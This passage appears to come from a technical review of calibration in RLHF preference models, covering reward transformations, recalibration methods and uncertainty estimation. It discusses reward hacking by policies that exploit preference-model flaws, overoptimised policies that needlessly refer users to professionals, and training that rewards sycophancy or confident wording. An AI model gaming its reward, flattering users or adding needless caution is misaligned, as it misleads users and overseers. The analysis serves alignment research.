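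The logarithm of the win probability has a neat interpretation. Imagine that the reference policy writes 300 responses, 100 of each kind, and that a randomly chosen person compares each one with the baseline. If the preference model is calibrated, about 50, 88 and 98 of them win. The 236 winners consist of 21%, 37% and 42% of the three kinds, which are the shares in the last row of the table. In Bayesian terms, the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on winning:

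$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{win}\mid y)}{P(\text{win})}.$$

A smaller β makes the condition stricter. At β = 0.1, the formula raises each win probability to the tenth power, which gives the chance that ten randomly chosen people would all prefer the response to the baseline.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from this Bayesian goal and derive the reward log σ(*r* − *r*<sub>ref</sub>), where *r*<sub>ref</sub> is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw score multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by ten, while the derived reward multiplies it by only 1.01. They doubt that a preference model can reliably tell two such responses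 apart.

The Bayesian interpretation holds only if the probabilities are calibrated. If people choose the third response in the table 80% of the time instead of the predicted 98%, conditioning on an actual win would give shares of 0.23, 0.40 and 0.37. The second response should then be the most common, but a policy trained on the model's probabilities would still favour the third.

Rewarding the probability and rewarding its logarithm also treat risk differently. Suppose one policy wins half its comparisons with probability 0.50 and the other half with probability 0.98, while a second policy wins every comparison with probability 0.72. The uneven policy has the higher average probability (0.74 against 0.72), but the steady one has the higher average logarithm (−0.33 against −0.36). Lambert makes the same mathematical point about the loss used to train preference models, where maximising the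 average probability would give a different result from maximising the average log-probability.

Bai and colleagues used the raw score but wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so beyond simplicity and earlier practice. They expected that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve a policy's worst responses. The next table shows how much each reward rises per extra point of score for responses far behind the reference response, level with it or far ahead.

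| Lead over the reference response | Score | log σ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid comes closest to what Bai and colleagues intended, because it rewards improvement fully when a response is bad and hardly at all when it is already good. The plain sigmoid gives almost no reward for improving a response that is either very bad or very good, so a policy that starts with terrible responses gains little by improving them.

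### Which scale errors matter?

If a preference model's scores are all three times too large, like Bo's score gaps, tripling β cancels the error exactly, because the optimal policy depends only on *r*/β. Developers usually choose β by trial, so they may correct a uniform scale error without knowing it. Balashankar and colleagues, for instance, tried values from 0.01 to 0.09.

No value of β can correct an error that differs between prompts. Suppose that on each of two prompts, two equally likely responses have a true gap of 1, but the preference model triples the gap on one of the prompts. The table gives the optimal policy's probability of writing the better response.

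| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the correct gap of 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Prompt with an inflated gap of 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The policy moves too far on the second prompt at β = 1 and too little on the first prompt at β = 3.

Some evidence suggests that scores behave differently from prompt to prompt. When Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for ten prompts, the distance from the diagonal varied a good deal between prompts. An uneven spread of scores is not necessarily an error, because responses to some prompts differ more in quality than responses to others.

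Once a developer puts the score through σ or log σ, adjusting β can no longer correct even a uniform scale error, because σ(3*d*) is not a constant multiple of σ(*d*). The error may still have less effect than it would with the raw score. If the scores in the three-response example were twice as large as they should be, the true win probabilities would be 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The log-probability reward would then produce shares of 0.21, 0.37 and 0.42 instead of 0.24, 0.35 and 0.42. The raw score at the same β would produce 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87 instead of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

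### Transformed rewards in experiments

#### The log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues tested their reward on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a small preference model with 220 million parameters. For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. They trained policies with many values of β so they could compare policies at the same KL divergence.

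The log-sigmoid beat the raw score at every KL divergence, according to both a larger preference model and a general language model. Responses with very high or very low scores became rarer. Policies trained on the raw score often turned answers into lists or advised users to consult a professional, and those trained on the log-sigmoid did so far less often. The larger preference model learned from the same human comparisons as the small one, so the two may share some errors. No people judged the results.

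They also tried the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting a reference score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than using the raw score. A score's zero point differs from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 may belong on the flat part of the curve for one prompt and on the steep part for another.

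The logarithm also helps when a developer wants to combine several goals. Suppose response A has a 0.9 chance of being good enough on helpfulness and a 0.9 chance on harmlessness, while response B has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw score gaps add up to 4.39 for both, so training on their sum does not favour A. Adding the log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B. If the two judgements are independent once the response is known, these products are the chances of being good on both counts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on the sum of transformed rewards produced policies with more balanced helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and more responses beat the reference policy's median on both.

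#### The bounded sigmoid

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the preference probability itself as the reward, averaged over ten reference responses per prompt. The aim was to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the preference model. Most of the experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn, and reinforces responses that do better than predicted. Very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, which can make training unstable.

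They trained a two-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback with each of several rewards, for one pass through the data. For each reward, the table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained policy to the reference policy, adjusted for length, and the trained policy's score out of 10 on MT-Bench.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
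| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score standardised by its running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one deviation either side of its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the policy. Standardising the scores didn't help, which is unsurprising because it mostly changes their overall scale. Clipping also failed, which is more surprising because a clipped reward looks bounded. It probably failed because the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the upper limit.

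The log-sigmoid did much worse in Fu and colleagues' experiments than in Wang and colleagues'. Fu and colleagues used a fixed KL weight of only 0.005, whereas Wang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. The log-sigmoid also used the 85th percentile as its reference, while the sigmoid used ordinary responses, so the log-sigmoid kept rewarding higher scores after the sigmoid had levelled off. The small KL weight probably exaggerates the raw score's failure too. When Fu and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 in a separate test, the policy's scores fell and its win rate improved. Capping the raw score had a similar effect.

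On Anthropic's helpfulness data, two Gemma models and a Llama model eventually deteriorated when trained with the raw score, and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma's win rate fell to zero. A Qwen model improved steadily with either the raw score or the sigmoid reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so a developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. The sigmoid also helped less under an algorithm without a critic, which supports their view that it works partly by making the critic's task easier. None of these experiments tested whether the preference probabilities were calibrated.

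#### Ranks

Balashankar and colleagues' InfAlign method rewards a response for its rank among the reference policy's responses. The three responses that score 0, 2 and 4 get rewards of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. Scores of 0, 2 and 40 would give the same rewards because the ranking is the same.

Using ranks as rewards removes scale errors that differ between prompts, but also any real differences in how much the choice of response matters. If the reference policy can write very many responses with distinct scores, the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt. The optimal policy then moves equally far from the reference policy on a prompt where one response is dangerous and on a prompt where all the responses are about equally good.

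This trade-off is right if the goal is to win as many comparisons as possible as judged by the preference model. Balashankar and colleagues prove that their reward is optimal for that goal at a given KL weight. They tested it with a larger preference model as the judge, which agreed with human labels about 77% of the time. At the same KL divergence, the rank reward had higher win rates than existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summaries. Sampling and scoring 100 responses for each prompt took about 29% of the total training time.

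A developer can apply a further function to the rank to suit how people will use the policy. If a product will write four responses and show the best, a steep exponential of the rank focuses training on the very top responses. This raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, compared with the best existing method. To protect against attackers who retry until they get a harmful response, the researchers instead used a function that focuses training on the worst responses, which improved results by up to 5%.

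They also report that the method reduces reward hacking. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the training data and rejected responses in the test data, and found that "calibrated" preference models were more accurate on the test than ordinary ones. That is puzzling, because they also prove that converting scores into ranks preserves their order. The conversion can create ties but can't reverse a pair, so any large gain must come from some other difference in how they built the two models.

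#### Normalising within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without a critic. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm reinforces each one according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Scores of 0, 2 and 4 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the original scores by three or dividing them by a hundred doesn't change the results, so this method also removes the scale for each prompt. Unlike ranks, it keeps the relative spacing, so scores of 0, 2 and 40 become −0.76, −0.65 and 1.41.

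Dividing the score by the standard deviation *s* pushes the policy in the same direction as using the raw score with a KL weight of β*s*. The KL penalty is therefore effectively weak on prompts where the responses score almost the same, where the differences are most likely to be noise. As training makes a policy's responses more alike, *s* shrinks, and dividing by it amplifies the small differences that remain. In a controlled comparison with 100 responses per prompt, Balashankar and colleagues found that their rank reward and a simplified GRPO gave similar win rates at the same KL divergence.

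### How training can break calibration

Optimising a score doesn't in itself make it miscalibrated. Suppose that all the responses to one prompt that the preference model gives a 0.9 chance of beating the baseline do win 90% of the time on average. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every response with the same score by the same factor, so the mix of responses at that score doesn't change and they still win 90% of the time. If the model is calibrated at every score level, its predictions remain correct even as the policy writes more high-scoring responses.

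This argument requires calibration on each prompt, not just overall. Suppose responses scored 0.9 win 98% of the time on prompt A and 82% on prompt B, and the reference policy writes equally many of each. Together they win 90% of the time, so the scores look calibrated. If prompt A also has many responses with higher scores, training shifts A's probability to those, and the remaining responses scored 0.9 come mostly from B. The preference model is then overconfident at 0.9, although none of its scores have changed.

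Errors in the highest scores can also go undetected, because few test responses score that high. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses score 0, and one in 1,000 contains a trick that raises its score to 8 but makes the response worse. A test on 1,000 responses would include about one with the trick, too few to affect the calibration error much. The table shows how common the trick becomes under the optimal policy, with an ordinary response as the baseline.

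| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Logarithm of win probability | 0.2% | 51% |
| Win probability | 0.2% | 13% |

Bounding the reward limits how much one error can affect the policy, but a small β removes much of that protection. All three rewards still give the policy an incentive to use the trick.

Finally, training can change the policy in ways that the formula leaves out, because a network can't adjust the probability of each response separately. If longer responses tend to score higher, an update may make long responses more likely in general, including kinds that the reference policy almost never produced. The preference model then scores text unlike anything in its training data, and the earlier evidence suggests that it tends to be overconfident on such text.

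#### Anthropic's train and test preference models

Bai and colleagues looked for this kind of failure by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They trained policies on the scores of one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only to check the results. Before comparing the two models' scores, they subtracted from each model's scores its average on a common set of responses.

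The two models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the train model gave the policy's responses higher average scores than the test model did, because the policy had learned to exploit errors specific to the train model. Larger preference models were more robust to this than smaller ones. The experiment can only detect errors that the two models don't share, so it probably understates the problem. If both halves of the data led the models to overvalue long answers, for example, that error would produce no gap between their scores.

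The researchers also had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different stages of training. The preference model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of this discrepancy arose because the preference model scored single responses added to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the policies at length, so the policies had also written the earlier turns. Counting only which response the preference model preferred, and not by how much, made little difference, which suggests that score gaps of the wrong size were not the main cause.

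In an earlier version of the project, overoptimised policies began to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of those in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still within the usual range. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the preference model learned a lot about what to avoid but little about what a really good answer to a harmful request looks like.

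#### Fresh comparisons

To remedy this, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons of responses from their latest policies, added them to the old data, and trained a new preference model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly every week. The new data contained many more high-scoring responses, the range where the old preference models had the least training data. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

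The responses were also harder to tell apart. The final preference model was right on 74% of comparisons from the original models and 67% of those from the newest policies. To check that the benefit didn't come only from more data, the researchers trained one policy using about 44,000 original comparisons and another using the same number drawn equally from three stages of collection. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that fresh comparisons produce better policies, at least for helpfulness. It is only indirect evidence that they improve calibration at high scores, because the experiment compared the policies' answers and didn't measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

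In newer work, Fu and colleagues report that the preference probabilities matched the policy's actual win rate well until reward hacking began. After that, when the raw score was the reward, the preference model's scores on held-out prompts kept rising while the win rate fell. The win rates came from a judge model. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons from a different run, which used the sigmoid reward, and agreed with the judge about 75% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

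### When the reward favours confident wording

Training can also make the policy's statements to users less well calibrated, because of the bias towards confident wording that Leng and colleagues describe in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (ICLR 2025). The formula for the optimal policy shows how much damage this bias could do.

Suppose a policy answers 70% of questions correctly. A claim of certainty appears in 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so answers with the claim are right 88% of the time. Now suppose the preference model adds 1 point for the claim, whether the answer is right or wrong, and β is 0.25. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of claiming certainty by *e*⁴, or about 55. The claim then appears in 99% of correct answers and 93% of wrong ones, and answers with it are right only 71% of the time, so it is nearly useless to the user.

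A calibrated preference model wouldn't prevent this if the annotators themselves prefer confident answers.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tested a more extreme reward on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training prompts contained wrong answers, and the policy earned 1 point for agreeing with them, lost 1 for contradicting them, and could earn up to 0.5 for confident language. A control model was trained on correct answers to trivia questions. The study then measured the calibration of the probabilities each model gave to the four options in 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

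| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 is small and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38), so despite the paper's title, the experiment didn't find a collapse. The paper suggests that the model resisted the training, since it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts beforehand. The algorithm, GRPO, may have contributed. It compares each response with the average of the four sampled for that prompt, so if all four contradict the planted answer and earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. The test also used the probabilities of the option letters, while the reward for confidence applied to the policy's wording,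 so the policy could have started to sound more certain without changing the measured error.

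## Can miscalibration be repaired, and does repair help?

A developer can often repair a preference model's probabilities without retraining the model, by fitting a simple function that converts the gap between two responses' scores into a probability. This works well when the gaps have the wrong scale, but it doesn't help when the model prefers the wrong responses.

### Four ways to recalibrate score gaps

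All four methods need labelled comparisons that the developer didn't use to train the model. Temperature scaling divides every gap by a single number *T*, chosen to give the lowest log loss on those comparisons. The earlier example of 1,000 pairs had an ECE of 0.062, and its best temperature is about 1.6.

| Pairs | Original probability | Score gap | Gap ÷ 1.6 | New probability | Observed share |
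|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.704 | 0.72 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.84 | 0.863 | 0.85 |

The ECE falls to about 0.015, roughly what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on this many pairs. Log loss falls from 0.604 to 0.577, and the model still ranks the same response higher in every pair. These figures slightly overstate the improvement because *T* was fitted and tested on the same pairs, but fitting a single number leaves little room to overfit. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% interval for *T* runs from about 1.4 to 1.9.

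Platt scaling adds a constant, so the probability becomes σ(*ad* + *b*) for a gap of *d*. This creates a problem for preference models. Swapping the two responses turns *d* into −*d*, and it has to turn *p* into 1 − *p*, but

$$\sigma(ad+b) + \sigma(-ad+b) = 1 \quad \text{only if } b = 0.$$

If the constant *b* in Platt scaling is 0.2, two responses with equal scores each have a 0.55 chance of beating the other, but these probabilities should sum to 1. For a model that scores responses separately, *b* should therefore be zero, and Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling with *T* = 1/*a*. Fitting on every pair in both orders gives *b* = 0. A nonzero *b* is useful for a judge that reads both responses together. If the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, setting *b* to −0.5 cancels the bias.

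Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins and replaces each one with the observed share in its bin, which would be 0.58, 0.72 or 0.85 in the example, without assuming any particular curve. This makes the ECE on the fitting data zero, so the method can only be tested on new pairs. It also needs a lot of data, since the share in a bin of 100 pairs has a standard error of up to 0.05. If people chose the favoured response in fewer than half of a bin's pairs, binning reverses the model's choice for all pairs in that bin. To satisfy the swap requirement, the value for the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 must be one minus the value for the bin from 0.2 to 0.3. Entering each pair in both orders ensures this if the bins are symmetrical about 0.5.

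Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the gap increases. Suppose four equal groups of pairs, in order of increasing gap, have observed shares of 0.55, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.80. The third share is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups and gives both 0.64. If the data include each pair in both orders, the fitted function meets the swap requirement and can't reverse a preference, though it can create ties. The method is weakest at the top step. If the favoured response won all of the dozen pairs with the largest gaps, the function reaches 1 there, and the log loss becomes infinite as soon as the favoured response loses a new pair with such a gap.

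### What the repair inherits from its data

A curve fitted to preference labels also fits the annotators' carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator who considers some pairs properly and flips a coin for the rest. Flipping a coin on 20% of pairs has the same effect as swapping 10% of the labels, so a true preference probability of 0.95 appears as 0.86. Fitting a temperature to such labels therefore treats inattention as divided opinion. A developer who knew the share of coin flips could correct for them, here by subtracting 0.1 from the fitted probability and dividing the result by 0.8. That share is hard to estimate because a preference has no correct answer to check against, so the paper proposes monitoring how consistent annotators are with themselves.

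A single temperature also can't correct errors that point in opposite directions. In the earlier example about length, a model's predictions of 0.70 were ten points too high when its favoured response was longer and ten points too low when it was shorter. The best single temperature is 1, which changes nothing. Adding a length term to the fitted curve corrects both errors. The new curve multiplies the favoured response's original lead by 1.06, then subtracts 0.49 if that response is longer or adds 0.49 if it is shorter. The probabilities still sum to one because the length difference changes sign when the responses swap places.

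Finally, the curve applies only to pairs like those used to fit it. In the earlier example where accuracy fell from 80% to 65% on unfamiliar pairs, the familiar pairs need a temperature of 1 and the unfamiliar ones need 2.2. Reinforcement learning keeps producing unfamiliar responses, so a temperature fitted before training can be wrong by the end.

*WildReward* tested recalibration on data similar to the data used to fit it. Its model scores responses by expected user satisfaction, from 1 to 4, so the gaps between scores are small. The sigmoid converts a gap of 0.2 to a probability of 55%, but the model was right on 87% of the pairs with gaps of at least 0.2, so its raw probabilities were probably much too close to 50%. *WildReward* fitted Platt scaling on half of a portion of RM-Bench, a test set whose better and worse responses often differ subtly, and measured calibration on the other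 half. The ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model.

The paper defines the gap as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. With that definition, every label would be 1, and the fit could bring the ECE close to zero for any model by making *b* very large. ArmoRM's 8.81% suggests that the researchers instead fitted the size of the gap to whether the model was right. Even then, both halves came from one benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the fitted curve would work elsewhere.

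### When recalibration changes a decision

Suppose a system accepts the preference model's choice when the model's confidence is at least 0.8 and sends every other pair to a person. In the worked example, the system accepts the original model's choice on 600 pairs, where average confidence is 87.5% but accuracy is only 78.5%. After temperature scaling, it accepts the model's choice on 300 pairs, where average confidence is 86% and accuracy is 85%. A developer could also find a suitable cut-off by trying several on the raw gaps, but would have to repeat that search every time the required accuracy changed, which calibrated probabilities make unnecessary.

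Scale matters again when a developer adds rewards from different models. If a helpfulness model scores A 2.0 above B and a safety model scores B 1.5 above A, A has the higher total. But if the helpfulness gaps are 1.6 times too large, A's corrected lead on helpfulness is only 1.25 and B should win, even though the correction doesn't change either model's own ranking.

The benefit is smaller when choosing pairs for people to label. Dividing all gaps by the same number doesn't change which pairs are closest to 50–50, so a developer who sends those pairs to annotators will pick the same ones either way. A temperature also makes no difference when choosing the best of several responses to a prompt.

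These methods also cannot make a single score meaningful on its own, because they work on the gaps between scores and leave the zero point undetermined. *WildReward* tries to address this by training on users' reactions to single responses. On 948 responses from held-out conversations, it separated accepted responses from rejected ones significantly better than models trained on pairs. However, it had an advantage because these conversations came from the same collection as its training data.

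### Repairs that change the ranking

#### Removing the effect of length

Huang and colleagues' method, described at the start, estimates how much of a score comes from length and subtracts it. Their preferred version fits a smooth curve of score against length, giving the most weight to responses of similar length. They applied several versions to 33 preference models on RewardBench. The best raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for subtracting a fixed amount per character. A few models got worse, by about a point. The average strength of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

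They then used the corrected scores to train policies with DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they paired the highest-scoring of five responses with the lowest-scoring. The table shows the results for one combination of an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy and a preference model. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares responses and a statistical adjustment removes the effect of their length.

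| Scores used for training | Win rate | Average length in characters | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Length curve subtracted | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

The crude penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The win rate is also based on the method's assumption that length shouldn't count, so it favours policies trained this way. Human votes provide some evidence that the method helps. When eight preference models ranked chatbots, subtracting the length curve moved six of the rankings closer to the August 2024 ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, and moved the other two further away.

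The correction doesn't fix the scale of the gaps. Because it uses no human labels, it also removes any preference for length that people share. The fitted length term described earlier needs labels, but it keeps as much of the length effect as people's choices support.

#### Matching Chatbot Arena ratings

Preference models also overrate particular chatbots. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the role-playing method ChARM) reports that several preference models scored answers from a preference-trained version of Google's Gemma above answers from chatbots that people clearly preferred.

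Chatbot Arena ratings imply a win rate for any two chatbots. With ratings *R*<sub>*O*</sub> for the overrated chatbot and *R*<sub>*R*</sub> for a reference chatbot, it is

$$P(O \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_R - R_O)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. CHARM adds one offset Δ to all the overrated chatbot's scores, choosing it so that the average predicted win rate over *N* prompts matches this figure:

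$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(s_i^O + \Delta - s_i^R) \approx P(O \text{ wins}).$$

The researchers then compare the adjusted scores on 20,000 prompts, record the winners, and train the preference model further on those labels.

This is closer to calibration than removing length bias, because it compares predicted probabilities with human votes. But it matches only an average. Suppose the overrated chatbot leads by 2 on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest, for an average predicted win rate of 69%, while its rating implies 40%. An offset of −1.51 brings the average down to 40%, with predictions of 0.62 and 0.18, but the method doesn't check those two predictions separately. If only the winners are then recorded, the new labels have the chatbot winning half the time instead of 40%.

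On RM-Bench, the accuracy of five preference models rose by an average of 0.74 points. The largest gain was from 69.9% to 71.5%, whereas further training on labels without the offset reached only 70.0%. The model that had overrated the chatbot least got slightly worse. A separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt added another 0.9 points, which suggests that a single offset did not suit every kind of prompt.

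The offset lowers the score of everything the overrated chatbot tends to do, whether or not people dislike it. Emojis, for example, appeared 2.4 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones before the adjustment, and 0.6 times as often afterwards. Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy and average win rates, so their results don't show whether the repaired model's predictions of 0.8 come true 80% of the time.

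### Preference models that estimate their own uncertainty

A preference model may predict 0.5 because people are divided or because its training data contained nothing similar. More data would resolve only the second kind, called epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating it.

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks that use the same frozen language model |
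| Ensemble of adapters | Eight sets of small trainable changes to the language model |
| Dropout | 20 runs of a DPO-trained model, each with random inputs to its last layer switched off |
| Bayesian linear head | A normal distribution over the weights of the last layer |

Each method gives a response a score and a range around it. Suppose response A scores 1.0 ± 0.5 and response B scores 0 ± 0.3. The gap is 1.0 but could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, so the probability that A is preferred is 0.73, with bounds of 0.55 and 0.86.

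Because scores have no natural zero, ensembles can produce misleading ranges. If one member scores A and B at 1 and 0 and another scores them at 6 and 5, the gap is the same, but A's scores have a standard deviation of 3.5. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a penalty that keeps every member's scores centred near zero.

The disagreement widens the bounds but doesn't make the main prediction less confident, because the framework averages the members' gaps instead of their probabilities. With gaps of 4 and 0, as in the earlier example of a divided population, it predicts 0.88, while averaging the probabilities would give 0.74. An ensemble used this way can still need a temperature.

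To check the bounds, the researchers introduce the expected bound calibration error. It groups pairs by their upper bound and counts only the cases where people chose the response more often than the bound allows:

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\max(o_m - u_m,\, 0),$$

where *u<sub>m</sub>* is the average upper bound in bin *m* and *o<sub>m</sub>* is the observed share. If 300 of 1,000 pairs have an average upper bound of 0.80 and an observed share of 0.83, they add 0.009. With an observed share of 0.60, they would add nothing. Lower bounds need no separate check, since the lower bound for A over B is one minus the upper bound for B over A.

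A model can get a perfect score by giving every pair bounds of 0 and 1. The framework therefore also ranks models by how often they are confident and right rather than confident and wrong. A prediction counts as confident when the two responses' score ranges don't overlap.

The researchers trained on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench. No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian head ranked highest in most but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods leave the language model frozen, and they did much better with one already trained on about 26 million comparisons than with a general-purpose one. Bound errors mostly stayed below 0.04 but rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest general-purpose model. A developer would probably gain more from a better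 starting model than from switching between these methods.

#### Tracking uncertainty in fewer dimensions

Estimating uncertainty about every weight in a network takes a lot of computation. With a million weights, the table of variances and covariances has a trillion entries. Zhou and Biyik reduce the problem by training briefly on a small set of comparisons and finding the few directions in which the weights moved most. They then keep a normal distribution over positions along those directions. After each new comparison, they update it with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings. With 100 directions, the table has 10,000 entries, and drawing sample models from the distribution takes little computation.

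The sampled models help to choose which pair to ask about next. If two of them give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the answer is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. If both give 0.5, the answer provides none, although the average prediction is the same. Scale matters for this choice because if the gaps behind 0.9 and 0.1 are 1.6 times too large, the answer is expected to provide only 0.27 bits.

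Zhou and Biyik report that, in simulated control tasks, their filter matched or beat four other methods on calibration and on how much it learned from each comparison. As discussed earlier, the order of responses in their test files makes the calibration figures hard to interpret. The policies trained on the filter's rewards were "competitive" with those from the other methods, so any advantage in calibration didn't lead to clearly better behaviour.

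### Does better calibration produce better policies?

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* tests which measurements of a preference model predict the quality of the policies trained with it. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, calls the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. The researchers used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine preference models each picked winners and losers from these responses, and the researchers trained a separate policy by DPO on each model's picks. People then compared the policies in 12,190 blind votes.

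Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of a policy's final rating, especially when measured in the preference model's weaker categories, where the correlation was as high as 0.80. This may be because a policy can exploit any weak area. How well a preference model ranked whole chatbots barely predicted the policy's rating.

ECE wasn't measured. The benchmark does include a Brier score, but it can't be the usual one for individual votes. The top entry scores 0.05 on hard prompts, yet it chooses the response people preferred only 69% of the time. Each wrong choice has a squared error of at least 0.25, so errors alone would bring an ordinary Brier score to nearly 0.08. The benchmark's score presumably concerns win rates between chatbots. In the published results for hard prompts, the correlation between this score and the policies' final ratings works out at −0.06, compared with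 0.71 for accuracy. With only nine preference models, even the correlation for accuracy is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9.

More fundamentally, this experiment can't settle the question because it used the scores only to decide which responses won. Dividing every gap by 1.6 would have produced the same training data and, apart from chance, the same policies. The same is true of the other DPO experiments in this section. Huang and colleagues paired the best and worst of five responses, and Zhu and colleagues took the higher-scoring of two. Zhu and colleagues' policy improved by 0.9 to 2.8 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where each result has a standard error of roughly two points.

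In *WildReward*, a Llama policy trained with the paper's reward model averaged 62.6% on six benchmarks, against 60.4% for one trained with the less well calibrated ArmoRM and 58.1% before training. This experiment also paired the best and worst of eight responses, and training didn't use the size of the gap between their scores. The advantage over ArmoRM must therefore have come from a better ranking or from chance, so it isn't evidence that calibration helps.

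*RewardUQ* didn't train policies at all, a deliberate choice to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments varies calibration while holding accuracy fixed. Such a test is easy to set up by adjusting the temperature, which changes the probabilities without changing any ranking, but the training method has to use the size of the gaps between scores. Reinforcement learning on the raw score meets this requirement, but retuning the KL weight would cancel a uniform change of scale. A test could avoid this by using the log-sigmoid reward, or by keeping the raw score and fitting a different temperature for each type of prompt. Human votes on the resulting policies, compared at the same KL divergence, would then measure the effect of calibration alone.
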